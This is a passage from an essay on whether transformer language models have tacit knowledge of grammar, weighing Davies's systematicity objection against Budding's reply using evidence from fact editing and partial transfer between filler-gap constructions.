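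Boguraev and colleagues suggest that incomplete transfer might mean that models capture human grammar imperfectly, or that the grammatical categories are fuzzy in people too. They point out that almost every syntactic theory allows exceptions and that human behaviour is variable and full of errors, but say they can't tell from their findings which interpretation is right.

The comparison is fair, because nobody has shown that people meet the strict condition. But variable behaviour doesn't show that the underlying states are fuzzy. A speaker with one filler-gap state would still make mistakes when tired and find some sentences harder because of the words in them. That variation would be in performance, whereas partial transfer concerns the causes of behaviour. The closest human evidence is probably *priming*, in which hearing a construction makes people more likely to use it or a closely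 related one. Priming between related constructions suggests that they share something in people too, but it can't distinguish the four explanations any better than a single transfer score can.

### Davies's denial and Budding's reply

Davies thought that networks of this general kind could not have tacit knowledge. Budding sets out Davies's three requirements for it. The inputs and outputs must represent something, which is easy to grant for text. The processing must be causally systematic. The inputs that fall under a rule must share a property that makes the same process handle all of them. Davies called this last requirement "syntactic structure", using "syntactic" for the physical properties of an input that determine its effects.

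His objection concerns the last requirement. Neural networks represent a word as a pattern of activity that changes with context, so the pattern for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" differs from the one in "a cup of coffee". If no pattern is common to all the inputs that contain the word, nothing ensures that one process handles them all, so the network is not causally systematic and has no tacit knowledge.

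Budding replies that the requirement is too strict. Transformers represent words with similar meanings as nearby vectors, and she argues that this closeness is enough for the network to recognise similar inputs and process them in the same way. Her main evidence is that when Meng and colleagues edited a fact in a model, the change carried over to paraphrases.

A simpler reply to Davies, which doesn't weaken his requirement, is that two patterns can differ overall and still agree in one respect. The activations (3, 1) and (−1, 4) differ in both coordinates, but both have the value 2.6 along the direction (0.6, 0.8), so a component that reads only that direction responds to them identically. For single words, the common property is even easier to find. A standard transformer starts with the same vector for "coffee" wherever the word occurs, except that some designs add information about its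 position. Context changes the vector only in later layers.

Grammar is a harder case, because no single word appears in every filler-gap sentence. The filler is "who" in a question and "the gazelle" in a cleft. The model has to compute a common property from different inputs, and transfer above controls is evidence that it does so to some extent. Davies's general denial therefore looks wrong, unless the transfer comes entirely from the output words or some other flaw in the test.

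Partial transfer is a bigger problem for Budding's own argument, which infers a common process from closeness. The two directions with a cosine of 0.6 are very close for a space with hundreds of dimensions. Yet an intervention on one has only 36% of its full effect on the other's signal, and separate heads may write them. Closeness is enough to establish a common process only if later components respond to both directions in the same way, which the researcher has to test separately.

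Budding's notion of closeness is also mainly about meaning. That suits her examples, since "The Eiffel Tower is located in" and "To see the Eiffel Tower, I need to go to" concern the same fact. But a filler-gap rule has to cover sentences with quite different meanings. A network that groups inputs by similar content might produce the animacy effect in the English experiments, though that grouping would be wrong for a rule of grammar.

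She does not expect networks to be completely systematic, which for her would mean scoring 100% on both *generalization* (the spread of an edit to related inputs) and *specificity* (the absence of effects on unrelated ones). Meng and colleagues' edits scored high but below 100% on both. She suggests that some edits may have missed the common factor, or that networks don't separate such factors cleanly because the same units serve several purposes. She also notes that Peter Hase and colleagues (2023) could edit facts roughly as well at other places in the model, so a common factor might extend over several layers.

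These are reasonable explanations for a small shortfall. At 40% transfer, though, the shortfall is larger than the success, and her argument sets no minimum level of transfer below which a factor stops being common. Budding's doctoral thesis from the same year, *What do language models know when they know language?*, goes further. It draws criteria for a common factor from the philosopher James Woodward's account of causal explanation, which relies on "surgical" interventions, roughly those that change one variable and leave the others alone. The thesis applies this framework to two methods from the technical literature and concludes that the evidence for tacit knowledge is promising but preliminary.

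The swap in the cosine example violates the requirement that interventions be surgical. It moved the cleft signal by 1.8 and a coordinate that should have stayed still by 2.4, so either shift could have caused a change in the output. To use Budding's framework for grammar, a researcher would need to show that the direction she moves in clefts is one that the model itself moves when a filler appears. If the question direction passes that test and the same heads write it in both constructions, the part of the effect that transfers has a common cause in Davies's sense, even if a cleft-specific state supplies the rest.
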